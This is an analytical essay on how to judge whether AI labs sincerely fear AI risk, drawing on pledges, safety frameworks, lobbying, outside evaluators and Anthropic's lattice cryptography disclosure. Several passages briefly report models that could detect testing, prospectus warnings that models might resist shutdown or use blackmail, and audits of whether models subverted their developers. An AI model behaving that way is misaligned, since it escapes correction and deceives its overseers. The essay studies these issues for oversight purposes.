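Protesters have asked for a simpler version. In July a few hundred people marched from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's to demand that every major lab's chief executive commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same. Sloan (2026) writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined because he admired a demand the companies could meet, and that he thought Anthropic's text had the same spirit with "a few extra clauses". The organisers, Stop The AI Race, say Hassabis told an audience at Davos in January that he would be open to such a pause.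 They also quote Amodei saying there that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race.

Even with the simple pledge, if five labs each promise to pause once the other four have paused, all five can keep their promises without ever pausing. One lab has to go first, or they have to agree on a date. Irving also doubts that a conditional pledge is much easier to get than a real pause, because a company that makes one has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies tend not to do.

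A better sign of sincerity is what a company does to make its condition achievable. It can pay for research on verification, as Anthropic promised to do. It can also name the labs that would have to agree, instead of leaving open the possibility that any startup could prevent a deal. Romero thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier. If so, an agreement between those two would be very valuable even if nobody else joined. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. This is a fair excuse for not having signed such an agreement, but not for failing to say what it should contain.

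### What a sincere racer would do differently

A company that races out of fear and one that races for money will both keep building, so outsiders need to look for choices the two would make differently.

A company that fears AI should want enforceable limits on itself, because it can't get limits on everyone else without accepting them too. Support for rules in general is weak evidence of sincerity, since a company in the lead may welcome a freeze that keeps it there. Support for rules that restrict the leader most is stronger evidence. Amodei has proposed that governments be able to block a lab's internal training runs as well as its releases, and he wants a waiting period for new models. Both measures would restrain Anthropic at least as much as its competitors. An insincere company could propose such rules in an essay if it expected them to fail, so a company's lobbying on actual bills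 is a harder test.

A company that believed its warnings should also accept verification. A lab that refuses inspectors can't expect its rivals to admit them, and without inspectors nobody can know whether a joint slowdown is happening. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An insincere company could make the same commitment, but it would have more reason to restrict what the evaluators see. Mowshowitz says neither lab has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Sincere labs have trade secrets too, so some restrictions are to be expected. Restrictions are stronger evidence of insincerity if they cover what a rival would need to see to trust the lab.

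A company that builds a dangerous technology only because stopping would be worse should be able to say when that would no longer be true. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. Amodei's promise also leaves out all three things that Anthropic's June essay says a credible pause has to specify: what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. OpenAI's release of Astra shows why it matters to settle these terms early. According to Rodriguez, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. If the company had said beforehand that such a finding would stop a release, outsiders could have held it to that.

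People who enter a race sincerely may stay in it after their reason for entering is gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would get one first. He left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their attempt. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, including many who had shared his fear. He later wrote that some were curious to see whether the bomb would work and that others worried about their careers. Their fear of Germany had been real, but they had not decided in advance what they would do if it proved groundless.

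The last difference should appear when a company is clearly ahead. The reason for letting a careful company lead is that it can use the lead for safety work that a company under pressure would skip. In Alexander's plan, the careful companies hold back a dangerous model until just before less careful ones catch up. A frightened company six months ahead could spend three of those months on safety and still be ahead, while a company that only wanted money would spend all six selling. Musk suggested in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. A company that does this gives up sales but keeps extending its lead instead of using it for safety work.

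Labs can reply that their lead is too small to let them slow down, and Amodei does say that the American ones are rarely more than a few months apart. That reply is much weaker when the rival is China. Mowshowitz reads Amodei as thinking the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Fear of China may therefore justify keeping American AI ahead, but it doesn't explain why American labs need to race each other.

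## Kept promises and lobbying as evidence of sincerity

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely is about the future, so nobody can check it yet. Outsiders can check whether companies kept promises that have already come due, and what the companies did when legislators tried to turn such promises into law.

A promise is the best evidence of whether a company is sincere when the company breaks one that was easy to keep or keeps one that was hard to keep. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of sincere companies and 30% of insincere ones would break an easy promise. A listener who starts with a 0.5 probability that a company is sincere should raise it to about 0.58 if the company keeps the promise, but lower it to about 0.14 if the company breaks it. If keeping the promise instead means falling behind competitors, suppose that 60% of sincere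 companies and 95% of insincere ones would break it. The same listener should then lower the probability to about 0.39 if the company breaks the promise, but raise it to about 0.89 if the company keeps it.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned of human extinction and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

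The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

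According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. If it meant the last of these, OpenAI hadn't missed any target when it disbanded the team. The announcement said that many other teams would contribute, so their work might have counted too. But OpenAI had called Superalignment its main research bet on the problem, and neither excuse explains why it kept refusing that team's requests.

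The pledge was also easier to keep than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. That makes the pledge more like the easily kept promise in the example, so breaking it counts more heavily against the company.

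The shortfall counts mainly against the sincerity of the people who controlled the chips. Leike and Sutskever, who wrote the announcement of the pledge, both left. Bob McGrew, a vice president, told the team that its requests for chips had been refused, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. The pledge did little to constrain OpenAI, because the public learned of the shortfall only from people who feared losing their jobs or equity if they spoke openly.

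### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a third version that omits this promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous. By the time longer laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could provide the strictest safeguards alone, and a report from the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers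 as "currently not possible". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also published a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

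The old promise was weaker than many people thought, and Anthropic let them go on believing it was binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, traces an escape clause through earlier versions of the policy. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

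Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change fairly favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. If Anthropic couldn't meet its own standard, it could pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and argue that the extra risk was small, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the last option. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that breaking a commitment officially now shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. Heidy Khlaaf was more critical, and in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute she called the change a strategic announcement "to show that they’re open for business".

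The timing supports her suspicion a little. The new policy took effect on the day that Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos. The company later judged the catastrophic risk from that model to be low, so the old promise might not have stopped it. But the company withdrew the promise just as its models were becoming dangerous enough for the promise to matter.

Pausing would have been expensive, so dropping the promise to pause is only modest evidence that Anthropic never meant it. A company that sincerely feared the technology might have done the same if it expected its competitors to carry on. But people who trusted Anthropic more because of the promise should give up that extra trust, since the company withdrew the promise without ever having paused.

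That same week, Anthropic kept a different commitment and lost a Pentagon contract as a result. It had refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is good evidence that the company meant what it had said about those two uses, but weaker evidence about whether its leaders fear extinction.

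### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, researchers tried to measure whether 16 companies had kept the commitments of 2023. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, seven months after it had disbanded its Superalignment team.

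OpenAI came first despite its record on the 20% pledge, which wasn't one of the eight commitments, so a high score doesn't mean a company keeps its promises in general. A company could also score low without breaking its word, because only one of the commitments was about publishing information, and a company that kept the others without saying so publicly could get no credit. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, but a company has good reasons not to describe its security in public.

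The promises companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because the signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks. Sixteen companies signed, and four joined later. They promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below those levels. Eight of the twenty had not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

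The other twelve companies published safety frameworks, but these are often too vague to hold anyone to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The field's youth partly excuses the low scores, but a company could reach 54% by copying the best practices of all its competitors. For anyone judging sincerity, the vagueness is a bigger problem than the low scores.

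The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gave seven outside reviewers evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. The reviewers graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with roughly a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling highly advanced AI.

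The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These new conditions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy, which the four companies made to governments in 2024 and which makes no exception for companies with careless competitors.

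There are reasons to treat the grades with some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the panel includes prominent researchers who were already worried about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The finding about pause promises is more solid than the grades, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

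Four competitors loosened similar promises, which suggests that competition was a major reason. The loosening doesn't show that they ever meant the promises, since companies that never intended to pause would have loosened them too.

### The September accord

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI), which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole system.

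*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026).

AI Central's newsletter post *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the companies promised only what they already do, and less than they had publicly demanded. The second complaint is fair in the case of Amodei and Altman, who had both called for government rules that month. The first goes too far, because some of the companies will have to change their practices if they keep the accord. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found in July that almost no company got a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that xAI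 had no audit or oversight body.

Signing it reveals very little about what anyone believes, though. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown, signed the same text as Amodei, so people can't tell from the signatures which companies are frightened.

Whether a company keeps the accord may reveal slightly more, because the accord now has dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Because hiring an auditor is cheap, missing those dates would count against a company, but meeting them would be only weak evidence of sincerity.

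### Positions on bills

Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic changed its policy because one company can't be careful while others race, it should be pushing hard for rules that bind them all. In early 2026, they thought it was doing less of this than its own reasoning implied it should.

The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and undergo audits. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, including sharply limiting the state's power to act before harm had occurred. After winning many of them, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

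In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained why Anthropic had not pushed for detailed laws earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he argued, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so such laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore preferred laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He says it helped to pass three: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, and SB 315 in Illinois, which also requires independent audits. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to require outside testing and to let the government block a model's release.

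Companies often say they support a bill's aims but object to its drafting, and the amendments they request help show whether this is true. A company that objects only to the drafting should propose wording that restricts it just as much but works better. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 don't fully pass this test. It preferred a law that acts mainly after harm occurs, which is odd for a company that warns of irreversible harm, since nobody could sue after human extinction. But it ended up closer to supporting the bill than its main competitors did, and Amodei has since asked for the kind of government power the company wanted to limit in 2024.

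OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 was that the federal government should set the rules on AI safety. That is a respectable view, and it fit with Altman's 2023 request that Congress create an agency to license powerful models. But in 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. A year later, Altman again welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A company that opposes state laws because it wants a federal one should work for a binding federal law, since otherwise its argument leaves it without rules.

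The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month. They also saw a gap between Demis Hassabis's public statements and Google's political behaviour, and called Google "largely uncooperative on policy". Hassabis runs only the AI division, so Google's lobbying is weak evidence of what he believes. The reviewers rated Anthropic's engagement with policy as generally positive. AI Central reports that OpenAI later dropped its opposition to California safety bills, in September.

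### Alex Bores and OpenAI

When OpenAI's leaders warned about the pace of AI in September, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that tech companies have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits.

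OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. "Right now we don’t have one, and that’s the big issue," said Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. The admission was frank, but it didn't answer Bores, because reporting an incident after it happens doesn't replace an audit.

About three weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, which calls for an independent outside auditor. If Bores is right about the state bills, OpenAI accepts audits when it can choose the auditor and faces no penalty, but resists audits required by law. A company that sincerely feared its models would have less reason to make that distinction, though it might still object to badly designed audits. OpenAI could respond to the charge by publishing the changes it asked for in Massachusetts.

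Bores has a stake in this dispute, because when he ran for Congress he became the first target of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many state AI laws. The fund started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and Brockman is one of its main donors. He donated personally, so his donations are better evidence of his own priorities than of OpenAI's. But legislators can reasonably doubt a company's calls for safety laws when its president pays to defeat someone who wrote one.

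In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June Amodei promised substantial financial backing for the company's proposals on testing and job losses. Such spending is consistent with real fear, but also with the sceptics' theory that Anthropic wants rules its competitors will find harder to meet. Anthropic could also easily afford the gift, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was earning that much in less than three hours.

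### One record, two readings

In November 2025 a critic published a long post calling Anthropic untrustworthy. According to the post, the company's leaders gave early investors the impression that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, then released models that did. The critic also accused them of quietly weakening the safety policy, making departing staff sign secret agreements not to criticise the company, and lobbying to water down SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. The critic urged Anthropic's staff to consider what circumstances would make this combination of actions likely.

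An AI researcher agreed that the post contained evidence of shady behaviour, but objected to its verdict that Anthropic was untrustworthy. He disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. He asked whether the post was comparing Anthropic with other labs, companies in general, or some other standard, and pointed out that lab leaders sometimes need to change their minds. Another reader replied that motives don't matter much if the question is whether Anthropic will keep its commitments when it has an incentive to break them.

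They were partly answering different questions. Someone can use Anthropic's record to decide whether to rely on its next promise without knowing why it broke earlier ones, but they need to know why to judge whether its leaders were sincere. One commentator listed several explanations for the investors' belief about the frontier: the investors may have read too much into Amodei's words, or he may have spoken carelessly, changed his mind, been vague on purpose, lied, or fooled himself. Only deliberate vagueness and lying involve bad faith, but in every case investors should be slower to rely on his reassurances.

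The record also undermines reassurances much more than warnings. A company that loosens its promises to be careful gives people less reason to believe it when it says it would stop, but little reason to think it secretly considers its product safe. Leike left OpenAI because he thought it wasn't taking the danger seriously enough, and its failure to provide the promised chips makes his warning more worrying.

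Checking whether a company's policy changes help or hurt its business can help tell a change of mind from bad faith. Leaders who respond to evidence should sometimes make changes that hurt the business, which leaders who only want an excuse will almost never do. Anthropic's record is mixed. It dropped its promise to pause in February, asked for binding rules in June, and delayed training its next model in the autumn. OpenAI gave its alignment team far too few chips in 2023 and 2024, but in 2026 it accepted California bills that it had previously opposed.

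Internal records would be more decisive. Anthropic's explanation for the new policy is probably honest if its staff were complaining about ambiguous tests long before February 2026, but probably not if they had privately concluded that their next model would trigger a pause. OpenAI's records of who asked for chips and why managers refused would show whether anyone was still trying to meet the 20% pledge.

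Congress may provide a test that doesn't depend on leaks. In December 2026, the newsletter Transformer described three federal proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models, as Amodei has requested, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. A company could honestly object to any of these proposals. But if it praises a bill in public while its lobbyists try to remove the approval requirement or the liability, that will be hard to explain as a change of mind.

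## Checking a warning without trusting the company

Promises, delays and lobbying give only indirect evidence of what a company believes. Sometimes a listener can check the warning itself instead. If a mechanic tells a driver that her brake pads have worn down to two millimetres, she doesn't need to know whether he is honest, because another mechanic can measure them. If he says only that her car worries him, she has nothing to measure and has to judge his honesty.

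### What makes a warning checkable

A warning is easiest to check when it makes a specific claim and states how to test it, what to compare the result with, and a deadline after which it counts as wrong. Heidy Khlaaf was asking for such details when she complained that the Mythos announcement gave no false-positive rate and no comparison with older tools.

Most warnings about advanced AI leave out some of the details needed to check them. In September, Amodei said AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize the internet within six to 12 months, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That warning has a date, but if September 2027 passes without such an attack, he can still say that a model could have done it but nobody asked it to. The version below, with invented thresholds, could be proved wrong.

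| | The warning as Mint reports it | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI could be capable of leading agents that take over the internet | One model, without human help, will seize half the machines on a test network of 10,000 and hold them for 24 hours |
| Method | Not stated | A government institute runs ten attempts on a sealed network with active defenders, and at least three succeed |
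| Comparison | Not stated | The best model on sale in September 2026 fails the same test |
| Date | Six to 12 months | 12 September 2027 |

The second version is narrower than what Amodei fears, because a model that passed on a sealed network might still fail in the real world. But both sides would have agreed beforehand on what counted. If no model passed, his forecast would be wrong, though he could still have meant it. A company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to set a date when everyone could see whether it was wrong, so offering one is mild evidence of sincerity.

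### Verifiable claims

The proposal that AI companies should make statements outsiders can test goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can support or undermine with evidence and arguments. It points out that airline passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions surrounding an aircraft maker, rather than the maker's publicity about safety. Its 59 authors include Jack Clark, Helen Toner, Yoshua Bengio and Khlaaf, who have since taken quite different views of the labs.

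"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends ten mechanisms for making AI developers' claims easier to verify. Four concern institutions: outside audits, red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), rewards for people who report flaws, and sharing information about accidents. Three concern software: records that let investigators trace a failure, tools for seeing how a model works inside, and methods that protect private data. The other three are secure hardware, detailed measurement of computing power, and public money for academics' computing.

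AI labs now use several methods that can help outsiders check their claims, including audits, red teaming and the study of models' inner workings. They also disclose some accidents, though OpenAI had no formal policy for doing so in September 2026. Detailed measurements of computing power would have been especially useful for judging sincerity. If OpenAI had published an estimate of how much its Superalignment team received, reporters wouldn't have needed half a dozen anonymous sources to learn that the team never got the 20% share it was promised.

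Brundage and colleagues proposed tools mainly to help companies prove that their systems were safe, secure, fair and private. The same tools can test warnings, since an evaluator who can look for sabotage by a model can also report finding it. But they conceded in a footnote that not every important claim can be verified.

### Outside testers

A lab has less control over government institutes than over other testers, because the government chooses the staff and the staff design the tests. The lab still decides whether to hand over a model, because testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is voluntary, as ABC News reports. Britain's AI Security Institute published Mythos's scores along with the weaknesses of its own test, but it could not have done so if Anthropic had withheld the model.

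Good access doesn't guarantee useful test results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results may reveal little beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable when testers move from a single model to several agents working together. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved a group of agents like this.

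Evaluators who work inside a lab can look at more than test scores. In September, Amodei and Altman promised to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's. METR was already at Anthropic by then, and it published its conclusions without the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the team members and chooses which staff they may question. Transluce sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

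Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' aims during internal use. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

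That last right is valuable because it at least lets readers learn where evidence is missing. Mowshowitz thinks, and I mostly agree, that OpenAI picked good evaluators and deserves credit for letting them in voluntarily, but that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

A lack of time also limits what evaluators find. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

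### Who picks the auditor

Conrad Stosz, who used to work on AI policy for the US government, has criticised AI companies for wanting to pick their own auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, sees a conflict of interest when evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In September California passed laws to set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators, and Governor Newsom asked a group of experts whether the state should require labs to embed evaluators.

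Under some plans for auditing AI, the state licenses private auditors and AI developers choose among them. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 crash. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to a more compliant agency. Government certification of the agencies didn't prevent this, and Scholl expects the same to happen with AI auditors.

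Most of today's evaluators are nonprofits, and some of their staff are very afraid of AI, so they may resist the pressure better than the rating agencies did. But they still depend on the labs for future access. The labs' own staff may also hesitate to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

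An evaluator that depends on a lab for access has a reason to be lenient, so its criticism deserves more weight than its approval. For example, METR found that Anthropic had publicly understated how fast its work was accelerating. That finding is easier to believe because it embarrassed the company that had given METR access.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that governments require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk could lose money by getting it wrong. This should work for ordinary accidents, but it would work much less well for the largest ones, because an insurer can't lose more than it has, and Anthropic has told investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A regulator could instead assign the evaluator and charge the lab for the evaluation.

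### Warnings in a prospectus

A share prospectus exposes a company to lawsuits, which a blog post rarely does. Under the Securities Act of 1933, American investors can sue over a registration document that contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that this liability distinguishes Anthropic's prospectus from years of warnings that carried little risk and were good for its brand.

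Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic told investors that its models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to keep themselves running. CBS News reports that the company also warned that a model that helps build its successor could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. Mowshowitz noticed that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, which leaves out who would be responsible.

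Courts sometimes have to judge something close to a company's sincerity. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration document isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors have to show that the company didn't really hold the opinion, or that leaving out certain facts made it misleading.

But the sentence about existential risk would be very hard to challenge, because it says only that AI *could* pose such a risk, and nobody can prove that it couldn't. Liability is a stronger reason to believe the statements about events, such as the delayed training run and the models that entered outside systems, because the company's internal records could show them to be false.

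Anthropic chose the lawyers who drafted its securities filing. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews such filings but doesn't vouch for their accuracy, so the real check comes from a court, which the company can't choose. The evidence stays private unless someone sues and gets far enough to demand internal documents, as Musk did with OpenAI.

### The lattice results

In November 2026 Anthropic said that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack lattice cryptography, a claim that outsiders could check. Lattice cryptography protects messages with math problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers think even quantum computers won't be able to solve these problems. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices with extra algebraic structure that makes them efficient. ML-KEM already protects much web traffic and Apple's iMessage.

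According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), Anthropic sent drafts to several cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November. By then rumours had spread that a lab had broken widely used encryption. Anthropic made the much milder claim that the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but had somewhat lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices.

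The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The assessment explains that the advance is asymptotic, meaning it concerns how the computation an attack requires grows as the problem gets larger.

An example with invented formulas shows why this matters so little today. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²), where n is the size of each structured part of the lattice. At n = 256, the size both standards use, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^1024, so the new one is far slower. At n = 8,192, the new attack is faster, with 2^2704 steps against 2^4096, though neither is feasible. For the real attack, the panel estimates that breaking the weakest version of either standard would take far more than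 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Stronger versions of the standards add more parts rather than raising n, so they don't get closer to the sizes at which the new attack is faster.

The panel confirmed that the result was important in theory and harmless for now. It also judged that the other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but may be safer. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an analysis for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) told organisations that use the standards to do nothing yet, because changing keys in a hurry was riskier than the attack. On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, said it had assessed the research and remained confident in them.

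The panel told organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. This was nearly the opposite of what the rumours suggested. The panel does expect somebody to improve the attack soon, and it wants engineers to make encryption easy to replace.

Anthropic chose who saw the drafts, including several members of the panel. An Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's website before the announcement, then said that the group was independent of the company, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Doubts about independence matter less here than they do for an evaluator embedded in the company, since any competent cryptographer can download the papers and disagree. A computer had also checked the proofs, though Knodel (2026), in *How to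 Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, cautions that a verified proof doesn't by itself settle what a result means for security. The panel had to assess that separately, by calculating the resources an attack would need.

Anthropic said its models had found no better attack using ordinary computers, but outsiders still don't know how much effort went into the search. The result is reassuring only if the search was extensive, lasting months rather than an afternoon. CIRG has asked labs to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

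The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who saw a draft, asked afterwards why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" to build up. That is a fair complaint about how the company handled the two weeks before publication, but it isn't evidence against the claim, which held up.

### The same week, a warning nobody could check

On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies didn't say which systems were affected. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's reassurance seems to cover only the published lattice work, and that people who know about the other discoveries have apparently had to promise secrecy.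 Outside experts had to guess from hints. One inferred from the government's guidance that the problem might be an attack on elliptic curves, a common kind of encryption, and might not even need a quantum computer.

The secrecy makes sense because publishing an attack on working systems would help criminals, but it means that the public has to trust both the companies and the agencies. A lab could publish a digital fingerprint of its secret report, then release the report once people have replaced the weak systems. Anyone could then confirm that the lab had not changed the report in the meantime.

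### Forecasts of losing control

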